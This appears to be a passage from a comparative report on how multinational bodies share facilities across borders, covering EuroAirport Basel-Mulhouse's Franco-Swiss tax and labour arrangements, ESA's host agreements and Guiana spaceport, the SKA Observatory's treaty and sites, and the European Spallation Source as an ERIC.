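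CERN keeps the internal tax, which in effect saves its member states money in proportion to their contributions. In 2018, France paid 14.1% of those contributions, Switzerland 4% and the other members the remaining 81.9%. If France could tax the salaries itself, CERN would have to pay its staff more to leave them with the same income, and the other members would bear most of the extra cost.

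## How do France and Switzerland share the airport at Basel-Mulhouse?

Basel's main airport, EuroAirport Basel-Mulhouse-Freiburg, lies entirely in France, 3.5 kilometres from the Swiss city. France and Switzerland jointly set up the public body that runs it. This body has no immunities like CERN's. It employs only about 360 of the 6,400 people who work at the airport, and most of the others work for private firms.

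### Who paid for the airport

The plan dates from the 1930s, when the Swiss authorities realised that Basel's own aerodrome would soon be too small, according to Capo-Canellas's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances* (2017). The two countries opened a provisional airport in May 1946 and signed a treaty about it in 1949.

The *Convention franco-suisse relative à la construction et à l'exploitation de l'aéroport* (1949) divided the cost of building EuroAirport. France provided the land and the installations it had already built. Switzerland paid for the rest of the initial works and could require that up to two-thirds of its money go to Swiss staff and contractors. The canton of Basel-Stadt took on Switzerland's obligations, with a federal subsidy of 30% of the building costs.

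In 1996 the two governments agreed that each had met its original commitments, and that the airport should pay for its own expansion. Under a 1998 agreement, they help pay for a large project only if the airport cannot afford it, and they split their contribution equally. France can count what it spends on land for the airport towards its half.

The two governments divide operating losses differently, in proportion to the passengers and goods travelling to or from each country. They would share any surplus the same way once the airport's reserve fund was full.

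### Who runs it

The board has eight French and eight Swiss members, appointed by their governments. Two Germans attend as advisers. The president must have a different nationality from both the director and the vice-president.

The president has the casting vote, so one country's members could in theory outvote the other's. However, both governments must approve the airport's master plan, large building projects and withdrawals from the reserve fund. They must also approve the budget and the airport's charges, unless their representatives on the board have already agreed. If a government does not reply within a month, that counts as approval.

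France alone controls air traffic, radio services and weather forecasting. The airport commander, who manages these services, is a French official and must apply French law. If the commander and the director seriously disagree, the matter goes to both governments.

### Three sectors and a customs road

The treaty divides the buildings and installations into three sectors:

- The **French sector** is for checks on people and goods travelling to or from France.
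- The **Swiss sector** is for checks on people and goods travelling to or from Switzerland.
- The **common sector** contains the runways and the airport's general services.

A fenced road runs from the Swiss sector to the border. Swiss officers check travellers at the airport, so there is normally no check where the road crosses the border. A passenger from Basel can therefore fly out without going through French customs, and under the 1949 treaty does not need a French visa.

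Local customs and police officials from the two countries can move the boundaries between sectors by agreement. In 1985 the governments themselves approved the transfer of part of a freight hall to the Swiss sector so that Crossair, a Swiss airline, could repair aircraft there. The space would return to the common sector if Crossair stopped using it.

Switzerland also grants traffic rights for flights to and from its own territory, as it would at an airport on Swiss soil. About 90% of passengers and 99% of freight travel under Swiss rights, according to Capo-Canellas.

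### What Swiss officers may do in France

A second Franco-Swiss treaty, signed in 1960, covers border posts where officers of both countries work side by side. It allows Swiss officers in the Swiss sector to apply Swiss customs and immigration rules as if they were in a Swiss commune. They can arrest people, seize goods and take the goods to Switzerland. They may wear their uniforms and carry weapons, which they may use only in self-defence.

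Swiss courts try anyone who breaks these rules, while French law applies to everything else in the sector. For example, a Swiss court has jurisdiction if a passenger hides jewellery from a Swiss customs officer, but French law applies if the same passenger steals a suitcase in the same room.

Swiss officers cannot arrest someone who is not travelling to Switzerland, unless that person breaks Swiss customs rules in the sector. The French authorities cannot arrest a Swiss officer there for official acts. This protection is much like the immunity of CERN's staff, but it does not cover the firms around the officers.

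### What the treaty left open

Under Article 6 of the 1949 treaty, only French law applies at the airport, except where the treaty or its annexes expressly provide otherwise. This caused problems with labour law and tax for private firms in the Swiss sector.

The two governments agreed labour law exceptions in 1960 and 1961, but only for work permits and social insurance. Airlines and other businesses with a head office or branch in Switzerland could insure their staff in the Swiss sector under the Swiss system. In 2002, EU rules requiring people to be insured where they work began to apply between France and Switzerland, and the governments made a new agreement to keep the exception. None of these agreements covered working hours or dismissal. The firms had followed Swiss practice on both since the airport opened, although the treaty indicated that French law applied.

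Suppose a mechanic lives in Saint-Louis, the French town next to the airport, and works in the Swiss sector for a Basel firm. The mechanic would have Swiss social insurance under an exception to French law that the two governments had agreed. The mechanic would also work Swiss hours, although the governments had agreed no exception for working hours. If the firm dismissed the mechanic, it could face a claim for whatever French law required.

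On **tax**, the governments promised in an annex to reach a further agreement on how French taxes would apply to the airport, the airlines and building contractors. They settled some details but never reached a general agreement. The airport and most firms in the Swiss sector concluded that they owed no French tax in the meantime, and the French tax authorities tolerated this for decades. The airport paid no company tax until 2015. Switzerland did not tax the airport's profits either, because it never believed it had the right to.

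### The ruling of 2009

Crossair, which later became Swiss International Air Lines, serviced aircraft and trained pilots for other companies in the Swiss sector. When France taxed its profits from this work, Crossair argued that French tax could not apply until the two governments made the agreement they had promised. The Swiss federal and cantonal authorities supported the company.

On 31 July 2009 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against Crossair. Because no agreement prevented this, France could tax profits that a company made on French soil, even in the sector where Switzerland had customs powers. Crossair owed company tax for five years between 1992 and 1998.

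The case concerned tax, but the court's reasoning suggested that the firms' labour practices could also be challenged. French labour law applies at the airport under the same Article 6, and the exceptions for permits and social insurance would not protect an employer who had ignored French overtime rules.

### The method agreement of 2012

France and Switzerland responded on the labour side with an *accord de méthode* (method agreement) on 22 March 2012 (EuroAirport, 2020). Firms and employees' representatives also signed it. The Swiss government's *Accord de méthode* covers firms in the Swiss and common sectors but not airlines. Its preamble links the airport's jobs and growth to legal security for the firms.

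The agreement lets firms keep their existing practice on condition that they negotiate it with their staff. EuroAirport's *Legal bases* lists the documents that put it into effect, including a rider to the employment contract, an agreement on collective dismissals and rules for mediation. They cover three subjects:

- **Working time.** Employer and employee agree on the hours, within the EU's limits. The wage must include any overtime premiums that French law would require. In the contract rider, as reproduced by Law Insider, a database of contracts, the parties state that their working-time rules are based on Swiss law, and the employee expressly consents.
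- **Collective dismissals.** The employer must consult the staff on how to avoid job cuts and find other work for those affected. It must also inform both countries' authorities.
- **Individual disputes.** The two sides first try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, they go to mediation that France and Switzerland provide jointly.

The governments justified this by arguing that the firms' conditions were equivalent overall to those under French law, partly because the firms paid high wages. This argument favours employers considerably on severance pay, because the agreement treats the ordinary wage as already including a provision for it when the contract has no severance clause. The mechanic from Saint-Louis could therefore lose the job after fifteen years and receive no separate severance pay.

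### Does the method agreement bind courts?

The agreement probably does not bind the courts. It does not mention them, and nothing in it prevents an employee from suing if mediation fails. It also has no ratification clause. Under the French constitution, parliament must approve any treaty that changes statute law. The 1949 treaty's annex lets the governments make exceptions by simple agreement, but only for work permits and social insurance. At CERN, by contrast, France and Switzerland amended a treaty to introduce the preponderant share rule.

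A judge might still reach the result the governments wanted. Under EU rules, a court can apply another country's law to an employment contract if the contract has closer ties with that country than with the place of work. The preamble uses almost the same words in referring to the firms' "liens plus étroits" (closer ties) with Switzerland. But the court has to decide this for each contract, and closer ties with Switzerland may be harder to show for a mechanic who lives and works in France than for one who commutes from Basel.

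### The tax agreement of 2017

The tax dispute took longer to settle. After the method agreement, a French member of parliament asked the government, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, to stop applying the disputed taxes. The member warned that 6,000 jobs were at risk and that Basel was considering freezing its funding for a rail link to the airport. According to Capo-Canellas, the uncertainty also held up investment, and Switzerland was under international pressure over tax at the time.

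France and Switzerland signed an agreement on 23 March 2017, and it came into force that December. Firms in the Swiss sector pay French company tax but charge Swiss VAT, which is much lower than French VAT. Instead of French local business taxes, they pay a tax on their capital to the canton of Basel-Stadt.

France could not agree on its own to Swiss VAT at the airport, because EU law determines where each member state's VAT applies. The European Commission's *Proposition de décision d'exécution du Conseil* (2017) therefore proposed an exception for the airport, and member states approved it in February 2017. France and Switzerland also needed the EU's permission for their labour agreements at CERN.

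A Basel firm that maintains aircraft in the Swiss sector now deals with a mixture of rules:

| Subject | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| Customs checks on goods to or from Switzerland | Swiss |
| Ordinary criminal law | French |
| Employees' social insurance | Usually Swiss |
| Working time and dismissal | French under the 1949 treaty, Swiss in practice under the method agreement |
| Company tax | French |
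| VAT | Swiss |
| Local business taxes | None in France, a capital tax in Basel-Stadt |

Airlines pay a separate charge for each departing passenger. It covers the cost of services that the French civil aviation authority had long provided without payment, and it was expected to bring in about 6 million euros a year.

The airport itself pays company tax under French rules, and the two states share the proceeds equally. Before they do so, 3.2 million euros a year goes to French local authorities to make up for the business taxes they cannot collect. In 2016 the airport's company tax came to 6.9 million euros. On that figure, the calculation would be:

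| | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Company tax paid by the airport | 6.90 |
| Compensation for French local authorities | 3.20 |
| France's half of the remainder | 1.85 |
| Switzerland's half of the remainder | 1.85 |

French public bodies would therefore receive 5.05 million euros, or almost three-quarters of the total. But the local authorities' share is capped, so they gain nothing directly if the firms at the airport grow. Capo-Canellas considered the cap acceptable because the authorities had received little more than that before and now had a guaranteed sum.

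### How the airport differs from CERN

France alone is sovereign over the airport, whereas each of CERN's hosts is sovereign over its own part of the site. France can also suspend the 1949 treaty in war, under a state of siege or for reasons of national security, a right Switzerland does not have. To do so, the French government writes to the Swiss government, and it must then pay for the airport's upkeep.

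Switzerland's main protection is the compensation France would owe for ending the treaty. Either government can end it at the close of a financial year on six months' notice. If France does so, it must pay for the works Switzerland funded, at their original value in Swiss francs less depreciation of at least 2% a year. For a building that cost Switzerland 20 million francs twenty years ago, France would owe at most 12 million. If Switzerland withdraws, France gets the building for nothing. A government that commits a serious breach is treated as the one that withdrew, and either government can take a dispute about the treaty to the International Court of Justice.

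The airport also has no immunity from jurisdiction, so people can sue it, and it is liable for damage caused by badly built or maintained installations. France had to negotiate with CERN when CERN's pension fund disputed a French tax, but a French court decided Crossair's dispute over a French tax, and the company had to pay.

The treaty gives the airport's firms no privileges, but they have some influence because they can take their work elsewhere. Both governments have changed or relaxed rules to keep them. Although three-quarters of the firms are in the Swiss sector, France had good reason to do so because two-thirds of the wages the airport's firms pay go to French employees.

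## How does the European Space Agency deal with a different host for each centre?

The European Space Agency (ESA) has its main centres in seven countries. No border runs through any of them, so ESA doesn't need treaties like those France and Switzerland made for CERN about police pursuit and contractors' overtime. Each host deals with ESA separately, under a convention that all the member states share.

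Annex I of the 1975 convention lists the privileges and immunities that apply in every member state, whether or not it hosts a centre. Agreements with individual hosts cover local matters such as land and permits, and need the ESA Council's approval. According to the text published by the United Nations, the convention places the headquarters in the Paris area, so moving them elsewhere would probably require an amendment.

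### One main job for each centre

| Centre | Country | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | Headquarters |
| Noordwijk (ESTEC) | Netherlands | Design, management and testing of spacecraft |
| Darmstadt (ESOC) | Germany | Control of spacecraft in flight |
| Cologne (EAC) | Germany | Astronaut training |
| Frascati (ESRIN) | Italy | Earth observation |
| Near Madrid (ESAC) | Spain | Science operations and data archives |
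| Harwell (ECSAT) | United Kingdom | Telecommunications and other uses of space |
| Redu (ESEC) | Belgium | Space security and education |

ESTEC is the largest centre, and most of the agency's projects begin there, according to ESA's *ESTEC*. A science mission typically depends on several host states. Engineers in Noordwijk manage its development, controllers in Darmstadt fly the spacecraft, and staff near Madrid plan the observations and store the data.

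Article IX of Annex I, as published by ESA, requires that goods and services move between the agency's centres free of charges and restrictions. An instrument sent from Noordwijk to Harwell now leaves the EU's customs territory, but neither the Dutch nor the British government may charge ESA duty on it.

### The Dutch and British agreements compared

The Dutch agreement, in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en het Europees Ruimte Agentschap* (2008), covers only ESTEC and came into force when the parties signed it. The British agreement covers Harwell and any later site in the United Kingdom. Both sides signed it in 2013, but it was still not in force six years later, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and the European Space Agency* (2019).

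| Subject | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Land under a notarial deed of 1966; ESA normally owns what it builds | Government provides and maintains the sites free of charge |
| Applicable law | Dutch law, subject to the convention | No separate clause, but ESA and its staff must observe British law |
| Entry by officials | With ESA's permission, which they may presume in an emergency | The same |
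| Security | No clause, so Annex I applies | No clause, but prior consultation on decisions that might interfere with ESA |
| Taxes | Exemptions include VAT, excise and energy tax | Exemptions include VAT, excise and business rates |
| Work permits | Not needed by staff or their families | The same |
| Senior foreign staff | Diplomatic immunity, but only for official acts | Diplomatic immunity, except for traffic offences and damage by vehicles |
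| Ending the agreement | Either side, on three years' notice | No right to give notice while Britain is a member of ESA |

The Dutch rules on families are more generous than CERN's. An ESTEC engineer's husband can take a job in Leiden without a work permit, while a CERN physicist's husband in Geneva must first exchange his card for a special permit. The Netherlands also ignores ESA salaries when it sets the tax rate on an employee's other income, although Annex I would have allowed it to count them.

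Annex I makes the inviolability of ESA's buildings subject to every member state's right to take "all precautionary measures in the interests of its security". Dutch police who cited national security could therefore argue that they may enter ESTEC without permission. Switzerland promised to contact CERN as soon as possible in such a case, but Annex I contains no similar promise. The British agreement would require the government to consult ESA beforehand, through a joint committee.

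The notice period in the Dutch agreement starts on 1 January of the year after notice is given. If the Dutch government gave notice in March 2027, the agreement would last until the end of 2030. Annex I would still apply after that, since the Netherlands would still be a member of ESA. The agency would lose the local arrangements but keep its immunity and most of its tax exemptions. CERN has no such common annex that would continue to protect it in France or Switzerland.

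The annex can protect ESA even where no host agreement is in force. ESA was running its centre at Harwell without one in 2019, but it already had immunity in British courts under *The European Space Agency (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1978*, which repeats the exceptions in Annex I.

A host that wanted to remove these protections completely would have to leave ESA. Under Article XXIV of the convention, it would then have to compensate the agency for any property lost on its territory, unless the two sides agreed on terms for ESA to stay.

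### The spaceport in French Guiana

ESA's rockets take off from the Guiana Space Centre, on the coast of a French overseas territory in South America. The base covers 660 square kilometres and accounts for about 15% of the local economy, according to Adam's (2021) report to the French National Assembly. The land belongs to CNES, the French space agency.

ESA needs two kinds of permission to launch there. The first covers what ESA owns, under the *Agreement between the Government of the French Republic and the European Space Agency* (2002), which the United Nations publishes in its treaty series. CNES lends the land free of charge, and ESA owns the launch complexes it has built on it but has no rights in the land itself.

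The second covers what CNES owns, including the control centre and radars. France has guaranteed ESA access to these since the 1970s through a series of temporary agreements. One covered 2002 to 2006, according to ESA (2002). Adam reported that its successor, signed in 2008, would need an extension beyond 2022. CNES and ESA later announced a five-year contract to run and upgrade the base, according to Behind the Black's *France's space agency CNES gives ESA 5-year extension at French Guiana spaceport*. ESA's launch pads would be little use without the French equipment, so these renewals give France some leverage even though the 2002 agreement is permanent.

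France also controls most of what happens at the base:

- **Range safety.** CNES writes the safety regulations, which bind launch companies and their subcontractors. It tracks each rocket and can destroy one that becomes dangerous.
- **Policing.** France protects the base from outside threats and enforces its criminal law there. If it takes security measures, it must contact ESA as soon as circumstances permit.
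- **Launch authorisation.** The French minister responsible for space authorises Arianespace, the company that has operated most of the launches. A launch outside ESA's and France's own programmes needs the consent of both France and the ESA Council, and France can refuse without appeal.

France accepted some limits in return. It guarantees ESA free access to its own installations, subject to French safety and security powers. If several users want the same launch pad, ESA's Ariane programme has first priority and ESA's other programmes have second, ahead of France's own. The 2002 agreement also gives France no right to withdraw unilaterally unless it leaves ESA.

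The other members pay for part of the base but don't have to use it. ESA covers two-thirds of the fixed costs of keeping the launch support facilities working, and France contributes a third of that share. France also pays the remaining third directly, which brings its total to about 55%. In a 2017 declaration, ESA members agreed to prefer the agency's rockets for government missions unless their cost or reliability was unreasonably worse. Adam regretted that the declaration was not binding. France had wanted a firmer rule, but other states, particularly Germany, resisted it. In 2023, ESA itself launched its Euclid telescope from Florida on an American rocket.

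### Who pays if a rocket causes damage

Under a 1972 UN convention, a country counts as a launching state if a rocket takes off from its territory. France is therefore liable to foreign victims of any launch from French Guiana, and so is ESA, which has accepted the convention. They split the cost according to the type of launch.

ESA is liable for flights in its own development programmes. France is solely liable for commercial Ariane flights. For Vega, a smaller rocket developed mainly in Italy, France bears one-third of the liability, and the states that took part in the programme bear the rest through ESA. SpaceNews reported that France was solely liable for every launch until it agreed to share liability for Vega and the Russian Soyuz. Soyuz flights from Guiana ended in 2022.

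Arianespace has to reimburse the governments, but only up to 60 million euros per launch. If a falling rocket stage caused 300 million euros of damage at sea, the governments would share a reimbursement of at most 60 million euros, in proportion to what they had paid.

| Million euros | Ariane | Vega |
|---|---|---|
| Arianespace | 60 | 60 |
| France, as host | 240 | 80 |
| States in the Vega programme, through ESA | 0 | 160 |

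Adam reported in 2021 that France had never had to pay under these rules. The risk still helps to explain why France insists on controlling safety, since it would be unreasonable to ask a government to insure launches it had no power to stop.

### Geographical return

Governments also expect contracts for their own firms when they pay into ESA. *Geographical return* is the rule that a member's share of the agency's contracts should match its share of the contributions. Annex V of the convention measures this with a return coefficient:

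return coefficient = share of the value of contracts ÷ share of contributions

The target coefficient is 1. If a country pays 5% of the contributions and its firms win 4% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8. ESA gives more weight to technologically interesting work, so a contract to design a sensor counts for more than a building contract of the same value. The convention sets a minimum coefficient of 0.8 at each formal review, though the Council can raise it. If a country seems likely to fall below the minimum, the Director General has to propose a remedy.

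The rule means that ESA cannot always choose the cheapest or best bidder. It also gives members a weaker reason to stay than it might seem, because a country with a coefficient of 1 that left ESA would lose contracts but save about the same amount in contributions. Its treasury might not mind, but its space companies would probably lobby hard against leaving, because they would lose customers and their place in projects too large for one country.

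Hosting a centre gives a country an additional reason to stay in the European Space Agency. A host that left would lose jobs and local spending as well as contracts, and it could not easily recreate the centre because the centre's work depends on the others.

### A new centre in Warsaw

Poland joined ESA in 2012 and will be the next host. It signed a letter of intent with the agency in November 2025, at a ministerial meeting where it also greatly increased its funding for ESA's programmes. According to ESA (2026), the two sides announced on 13 July 2026 that a centre for civil security and resilience would open in Warsaw. Rzeczpospolita's *Wielkie zwycięstwo Warszawy* (2026) reported that seven Polish cities had competed for it.

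The timing of the centre suggests that a government can improve its chances of becoming a host by paying more, though ESA did not describe the centre as a reward for the extra money. The centre will also work on technology with civilian and military uses, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Ekspertka* (2026). This overlaps somewhat with the security work at Redu, and ESA says the two centres will complement each other.

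In July, the centre's cost and exact location were still unknown, according to Interia Biznes' *Nowe centrum kosmiczne powstanie w Warszawie* (2026). ESA and Poland also had to finalise the arrangements the centre needs before it can operate, and they planned the first preparatory activities for 2027.

### What Britain kept and lost after Brexit

Britain left the European Union in January 2020 but stayed in ESA, which is not an EU body and also includes Norway and Switzerland. The Harwell centre stayed open, and British firms kept their claim to a share of the contracts that ESA funds from its members' contributions. By September 2021, Britain was one of only six countries to have ratified the 2017 declaration on launchers, while France was still preparing to do so.

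Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, was different because the EU owns it and pays for most of it. ESA manages much of the development, but geographical return does not apply to the EU's money. The British company Surrey Satellite Technology had supplied the navigation payloads for 34 of the satellites. But the EU's security rules barred firms from outside the EU from working on the most sensitive parts of the system, and British firms began to lose this work in 2018, while Britain was still in the EU.

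The British government also lost its part in developing the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal for the police, armed forces and other official users. It might have negotiated access as an outsider, but it did not want its armed forces to rely on a system whose security it could not check. In August 2018 it budgeted 92 million pounds to study a British alternative, and at the end of November it gave up on using Galileo for defence. By its own estimate, Britain had spent 1.2 billion pounds on the programme. The government dropped the plan for a British system in 2020. Ordinary phones in Britain can still use Galileo's open signal.

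Britain had even hosted Galileo's backup security monitoring centre, at Swanwick in the south of England. In January 2018, two years before Britain left, the EU decided to move the centre to Spain.

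## How do the SKA Observatory and the European Spallation Source split one facility between countries?

The SKA Observatory (SKAO) and the European Spallation Source (ESS) each run one research facility with parts in different countries. SKAO has a radio telescope in Australia, another in South Africa and its headquarters in Britain. ESS has a neutron source in Lund, Sweden, and a data and software centre across a narrow strait in Copenhagen, Denmark. Governments founded SKAO by treaty, as they did CERN and ESA, and it has similar immunities. ESS, which has no immunities, is a *European Research Infrastructure Consortium* (ERIC), a legal form that the EU created by regulation for research facilities that several states own.

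### Why the SKA has two sites

The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) consists of two telescopes, each combining signals from many receivers spread across a dry, thinly populated region. According to Lab Online's *Australia set to co-host the world's largest telescope* (2020), Western Australia will have more than 130,000 antennas and South Africa will have 200 dishes. The antennas pick up low frequencies and the dishes higher ones.

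Australia and South Africa had competed to host the whole project. An advisory committee judged both sites suitable and narrowly preferred South Africa. In May 2012 the countries planning the SKA decided to use both sites, to keep both candidates in the project and use the telescopes each had already built. Australia received the low-frequency part, according to CSIRO, its national science agency. The 64 dishes of MeerKAT, South Africa's existing telescope, will become part of the new array there.

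This compromise was possible because antennas and dishes are different instruments and do not need to be near each other. CERN could not have divided a circular accelerator this way. The split presumably raises costs, since each site needs its own power supply, data links and maintenance crews.

### A treaty that needed all three hosts

Seven countries signed the SKA treaty in Rome on 12 March 2019. The text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023), required ratification by the three hosts (Australia, South Africa and Britain) and two other signatories before it could take effect. Any host could therefore have blocked SKAO's creation. Italy and the Netherlands provided the other two ratifications, and the convention came into force on 15 January 2021.

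The SKA Observatory's headquarters are at Jodrell Bank, an observatory near Manchester. The SKAO Council would have to vote unanimously to move them or to replace Australia or South Africa as a host, and every member would then have to accept an amendment to the treaty. Each host can therefore veto its own replacement. CERN, by contrast, can move its seat with a two-thirds majority.

SKAO also has a separate agreement with each host, and the Council had to approve all three unanimously. These agreements add local details to a protocol on privileges that applies in every member state, much as ESA's host agreements add to its Annex I. The Australian and South African agreements are essentially the same, differing where the two legal systems require it. Both governments must protect the telescopes from radio interference, according to SKAO, and the observatory must meet or exceed local and national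 laws on health, safety and the environment. In Australia, a committee of SKAO managers and government officials monitors how the agreement is working, under the *SKAO-Australia Host Country Agreement Monitoring Committee Terms of Reference* (Ball, 2023).

### What SKAO's immunity covers

Nobody can sue SKAO over its official activities unless the Council waives its immunity or an exception in the protocol applies. The exceptions include accidents with SKAO vehicles and counterclaims in cases SKAO started. Officials need permission from the Director-General or the head of the premises to enter, though they can assume they have it in a fire or similar emergency. Unlike ESA's annex, SKAO's protocol has no exception for a member state's security.

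SKAO's archives, which are defined to include computer data, are inviolable "wherever they may be located and by whomsoever held". A court in a member state therefore could not seize observations belonging to SKAO from a university's servers.

Some national rules still apply to SKAO. It pays no import duty on substantial equipment for official use, but Australian quarantine officers can inspect a container of its antennas like any other. SKAO salaries are exempt from income tax, but a member state may tax its own nationals and permanent residents. An Australian engineer in Perth may pay income tax while a Dutch colleague on the same salary pays none.

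### Who owns the land and the telescopes

The protocol protects any site that SKAO alone occupies for its official work, whoever owns it, so SKAO does not need to buy land. CSIRO leases the Australian site from the state of Western Australia, and South Africa's National Research Foundation bought the farms around the South African one. Read literally, the protocol does not cover a building that SKAO shares with CSIRO. This could cause difficulty in Australia, where CSIRO runs its own telescope at the same observatory.

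SKAO can own the equipment it installs. A country that withdraws has no claim on SKAO's assets, so if Australia left, the telescope on its soil would still belong to SKAO. If the members dissolved SKAO, they would sell the assets and share the proceeds in proportion to their contributions, but only after SKAO had met its obligations to the hosts, including dismantling the telescopes.

The Australian site is on the traditional land of the Wajarri Yamatji. Australian law lets Indigenous groups with native title, a right to land based on their own laws and customs, negotiate binding agreements on how others may use it. The host agreement with Australia recognised that such an agreement was due before construction began, and the parties concluded it in 2022. The Wajarri Yamatji, who have no seat on the SKAO Council, thus had a say in what the observatory could build and where. In South Africa,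 the project's organisers signed a memorandum with the San Council, which represents descendants of the region's earliest inhabitants.

### Radio silence

SKAO depends on each host country to restrict what other people do near its telescopes. A radio telescope detects signals far weaker than those of a mobile phone, so a phone mast 20 kilometres away could spoil an observation. The inviolability of SKAO's land gives little protection against such interference, because nobody has to enter the land to cause it.

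South Africa has a special law, the Astronomy Geographic Advantage Act of 2007, that lets the science minister declare protected areas and restrict radio transmissions there. Most of the Northern Cape province is now such an area. Australia uses its ordinary system of radio licences. Its communications regulator has created a quiet zone around the observatory, with the strictest rules in the inner 70 kilometres.

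These laws give the hosts considerable power over the telescopes, since a parliament could relax them to give farmers better phone coverage. The government would then probably breach its host agreement, but SKAO has no power to switch off a mast. Disputes about the convention go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration if negotiation fails, and an award could take years. Neither host can do much about interference from other countries' satellites.

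### How SKAO's members share votes and money

Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a two-thirds majority. Budgets need a two-thirds majority both of the members voting and of votes weighted by members' financial shares in the project.

If SKAO had ten members and four of them paid 70% of the cost, neither those four nor the other six could pass a budget against the other group. The four would have only 40% of the votes by number, and the six would have only 30% when votes are weighted by contribution. A host could block a budget alone only if it paid more than a third of the total.

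The Council has to approve the schedule of contributions unanimously, and no member has to pay more than it has agreed to. Australia and South Africa get no extra votes for hosting. If they make something available, such as an existing telescope, its value normally counts towards their contribution to a later phase of the SKA instead of the current one. The Council has to approve a later phase first, and members can choose whether to join it, so a host may wait a long time for this credit unless it negotiates better terms.

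SKA Observatory members receive telescope time in proportion to their share in the project. Contracts awarded to each member's firms should "broadly" reflect what that member pays, a looser requirement than ESA's return coefficient. No member can withdraw before January 2031, ten years after the convention took effect. After that, a member can withdraw with twelve months' notice if it has met its obligations.

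### What an ERIC is

The European Commission's 2009 slides *The Community legal framework for a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC)* list "a faster process than creating an international organisation" among the aims of the new legal form. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009), the founding members apply to the Commission with draft statutes and a technical description, and the host state declares that it recognises the ERIC as an international body for VAT and excise duty. If the Commission approves, its decision creates the ERIC, and no national parliament has to ratify a treaty.

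This last step was quick for ESS. According to EU Monitor's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015), the Commission adopted the decision on 19 August 2015 and it took effect twelve days later. The SKA convention took 22 months from signature to entry into force. But the members of ESS had chosen Lund in 2009 and took six years to reach that point, so they still had long negotiations about money despite the regulation. Construction began in 2014, while a Swedish company was still in charge.

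The regulation and ESS's statutes give the consortium the following status:

- **Legal personality.** Every EU state must give an ERIC the widest legal capacity that its law gives to any legal entity. ESS can therefore buy property in Denmark or sue a supplier in Spain.
- **Tax.** ESS pays no VAT on purchases of more than 300 euros for its official, non-economic work. A detector for 25,000 euros qualifies, but a chair for 250 does not.
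- **Liability.** ESS is liable for its own debts. Each member's liability stops at its annual contribution, and ESS has to insure itself against the risks of building and running the facility.
- **Purpose.** The main work must be non-economic, with only limited commercial activity on the side, which would be an obstacle for an AI developer that sells access to its models.

The regulation and the statutes give ESS no immunity from jurisdiction and contain no rule that keeps officials out. A construction firm with an unpaid bill can sue ESS in an ordinary court, which the firms that dug CERN's LEP tunnel could not do. Police with a warrant can search its laboratories. ESS also needs licences from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, a position that Roy, who worked on accelerator safety at CERN, wanted CERN to avoid.

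The regulation lists the sources of law that govern an ERIC's creation and internal functioning in order. EU law comes first, then the law of the state where the ERIC has its seat (Sweden, in this case) for matters EU law does not fully cover, and then the ERIC's statutes and the rules made under them. This order would matter in a dispute over whether the ESS Council had properly dismissed a director, for example, but a building permit or a burglary would fall under the law of the country where the site in question is located.

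The Court of Justice of the EU hears disputes about ESS among its members, and disputes between the members and ESS. If an ERIC seriously breaches the regulation or other applicable law and does not correct the breach, the Commission can repeal the decision that created it, which leads to its dissolution. No outside body has comparable power over SKAO.

### Which law covers the centre in Copenhagen

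At ESS, an accelerator fires protons at a rotating tungsten target, which releases neutrons that scientists use to study the structure of materials. The measurements go to the centre in Copenhagen, which stores the data and writes the software for running instruments, simulating experiments and analysing results. The *Statutes of the European Spallation Source ERIC* (2021) describe the centre as a fully integrated part of the organization. The centre was to have 60 to 65 of the 494 staff once the facility was in normal operation.

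The ESS statutes apply the employment law of the country where a person habitually works. A programmer based in Copenhagen therefore has a contract under Danish law, even if her manager is in Lund and she sometimes works there. Unlike the contractors' employees who cross the border inside CERN, most people at ESS have one usual workplace, so this ordinary EU rule is enough.

The ESS statutes have no special rule for the centre's computers. Danish law applies to them because they are in Denmark, including the rules on fire safety and police searches. A Danish court could order the seizure of a server even if all its data came from Lund, since ESS has no protection like that of SKAO's archives. Swedish law still plays a part in internal matters, such as how the Council approves the centre's budget.

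The regulation's preamble states that an ERIC may operate in a second state, whose law should apply to matters named in the statutes. Because Sweden and Denmark are both in the EU, ESS can move equipment between Lund and Copenhagen without customs duties.

### What Sweden and Denmark paid

Votes in the ESS Council depend on members' financial contributions. Until operation begins, each member's votes are proportional to the amount it has promised for construction. The table lists those amounts in 2013 prices, from the 2021 version of the statutes, and each member's resulting share of the votes.

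| Member | Contribution (million euros) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 645.0 | 36.3% |
| Denmark | 230.0 | 12.9% |
| Germany | 202.5 | 11.4% |
| United Kingdom | 184.3 | 10.4% |
| Nine other members | 515.7 | 29.0% |

ESS members need at least 67% of the votes to approve an annual budget, appoint the Director General or wind up the organization. On these figures, Sweden can block any of these decisions alone if every member attends. Denmark would need allies, such as Germany and Britain together. France and Switzerland have no such advantage at CERN.

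Denmark paid for much more than the centre on its own soil, which had a construction budget of only 32 million euros. ESS calls both countries hosts, but its statutes refer to a single host state, and the Commission's decision names Sweden. Sweden therefore took on a risk that Denmark did not, because the members will share the cost of dismantling ESS only up to the equivalent of three years' operating costs, and the host state pays anything above that. At the planned operating cost of 140 million euros a year, the limit would be 420 million. Dismantling was estimated to cost 177 million, so Sweden would have to pay extra only if the cost more than doubled.

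ESS construction has cost more than planned. The pandemic and technical problems delayed the project by two years, according to ESS. In December 2022, Research Professional News reported that the members planned to contribute another 550 million euros (*Member countries agree to cover cost hike after Covid-19 pandemic delays construction*). Sweden had already promised more money, and its education minister said that it was acting "as host country", The Local reported. Sweden has had some return on this spending, as Swedish companies did well in the competition for ESS orders, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Swedish investments in ESS are producing good effects* (2022).

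### How Britain takes part in ESS from outside the EU

Britain became a full member of ESS on 10 June 2016, two weeks before it voted to leave the EU. It could stay afterwards because countries outside the EU can belong to an ERIC, as Norway and Switzerland do. They must recognise the ERIC's legal personality and give it equivalent treatment on tax and procurement.

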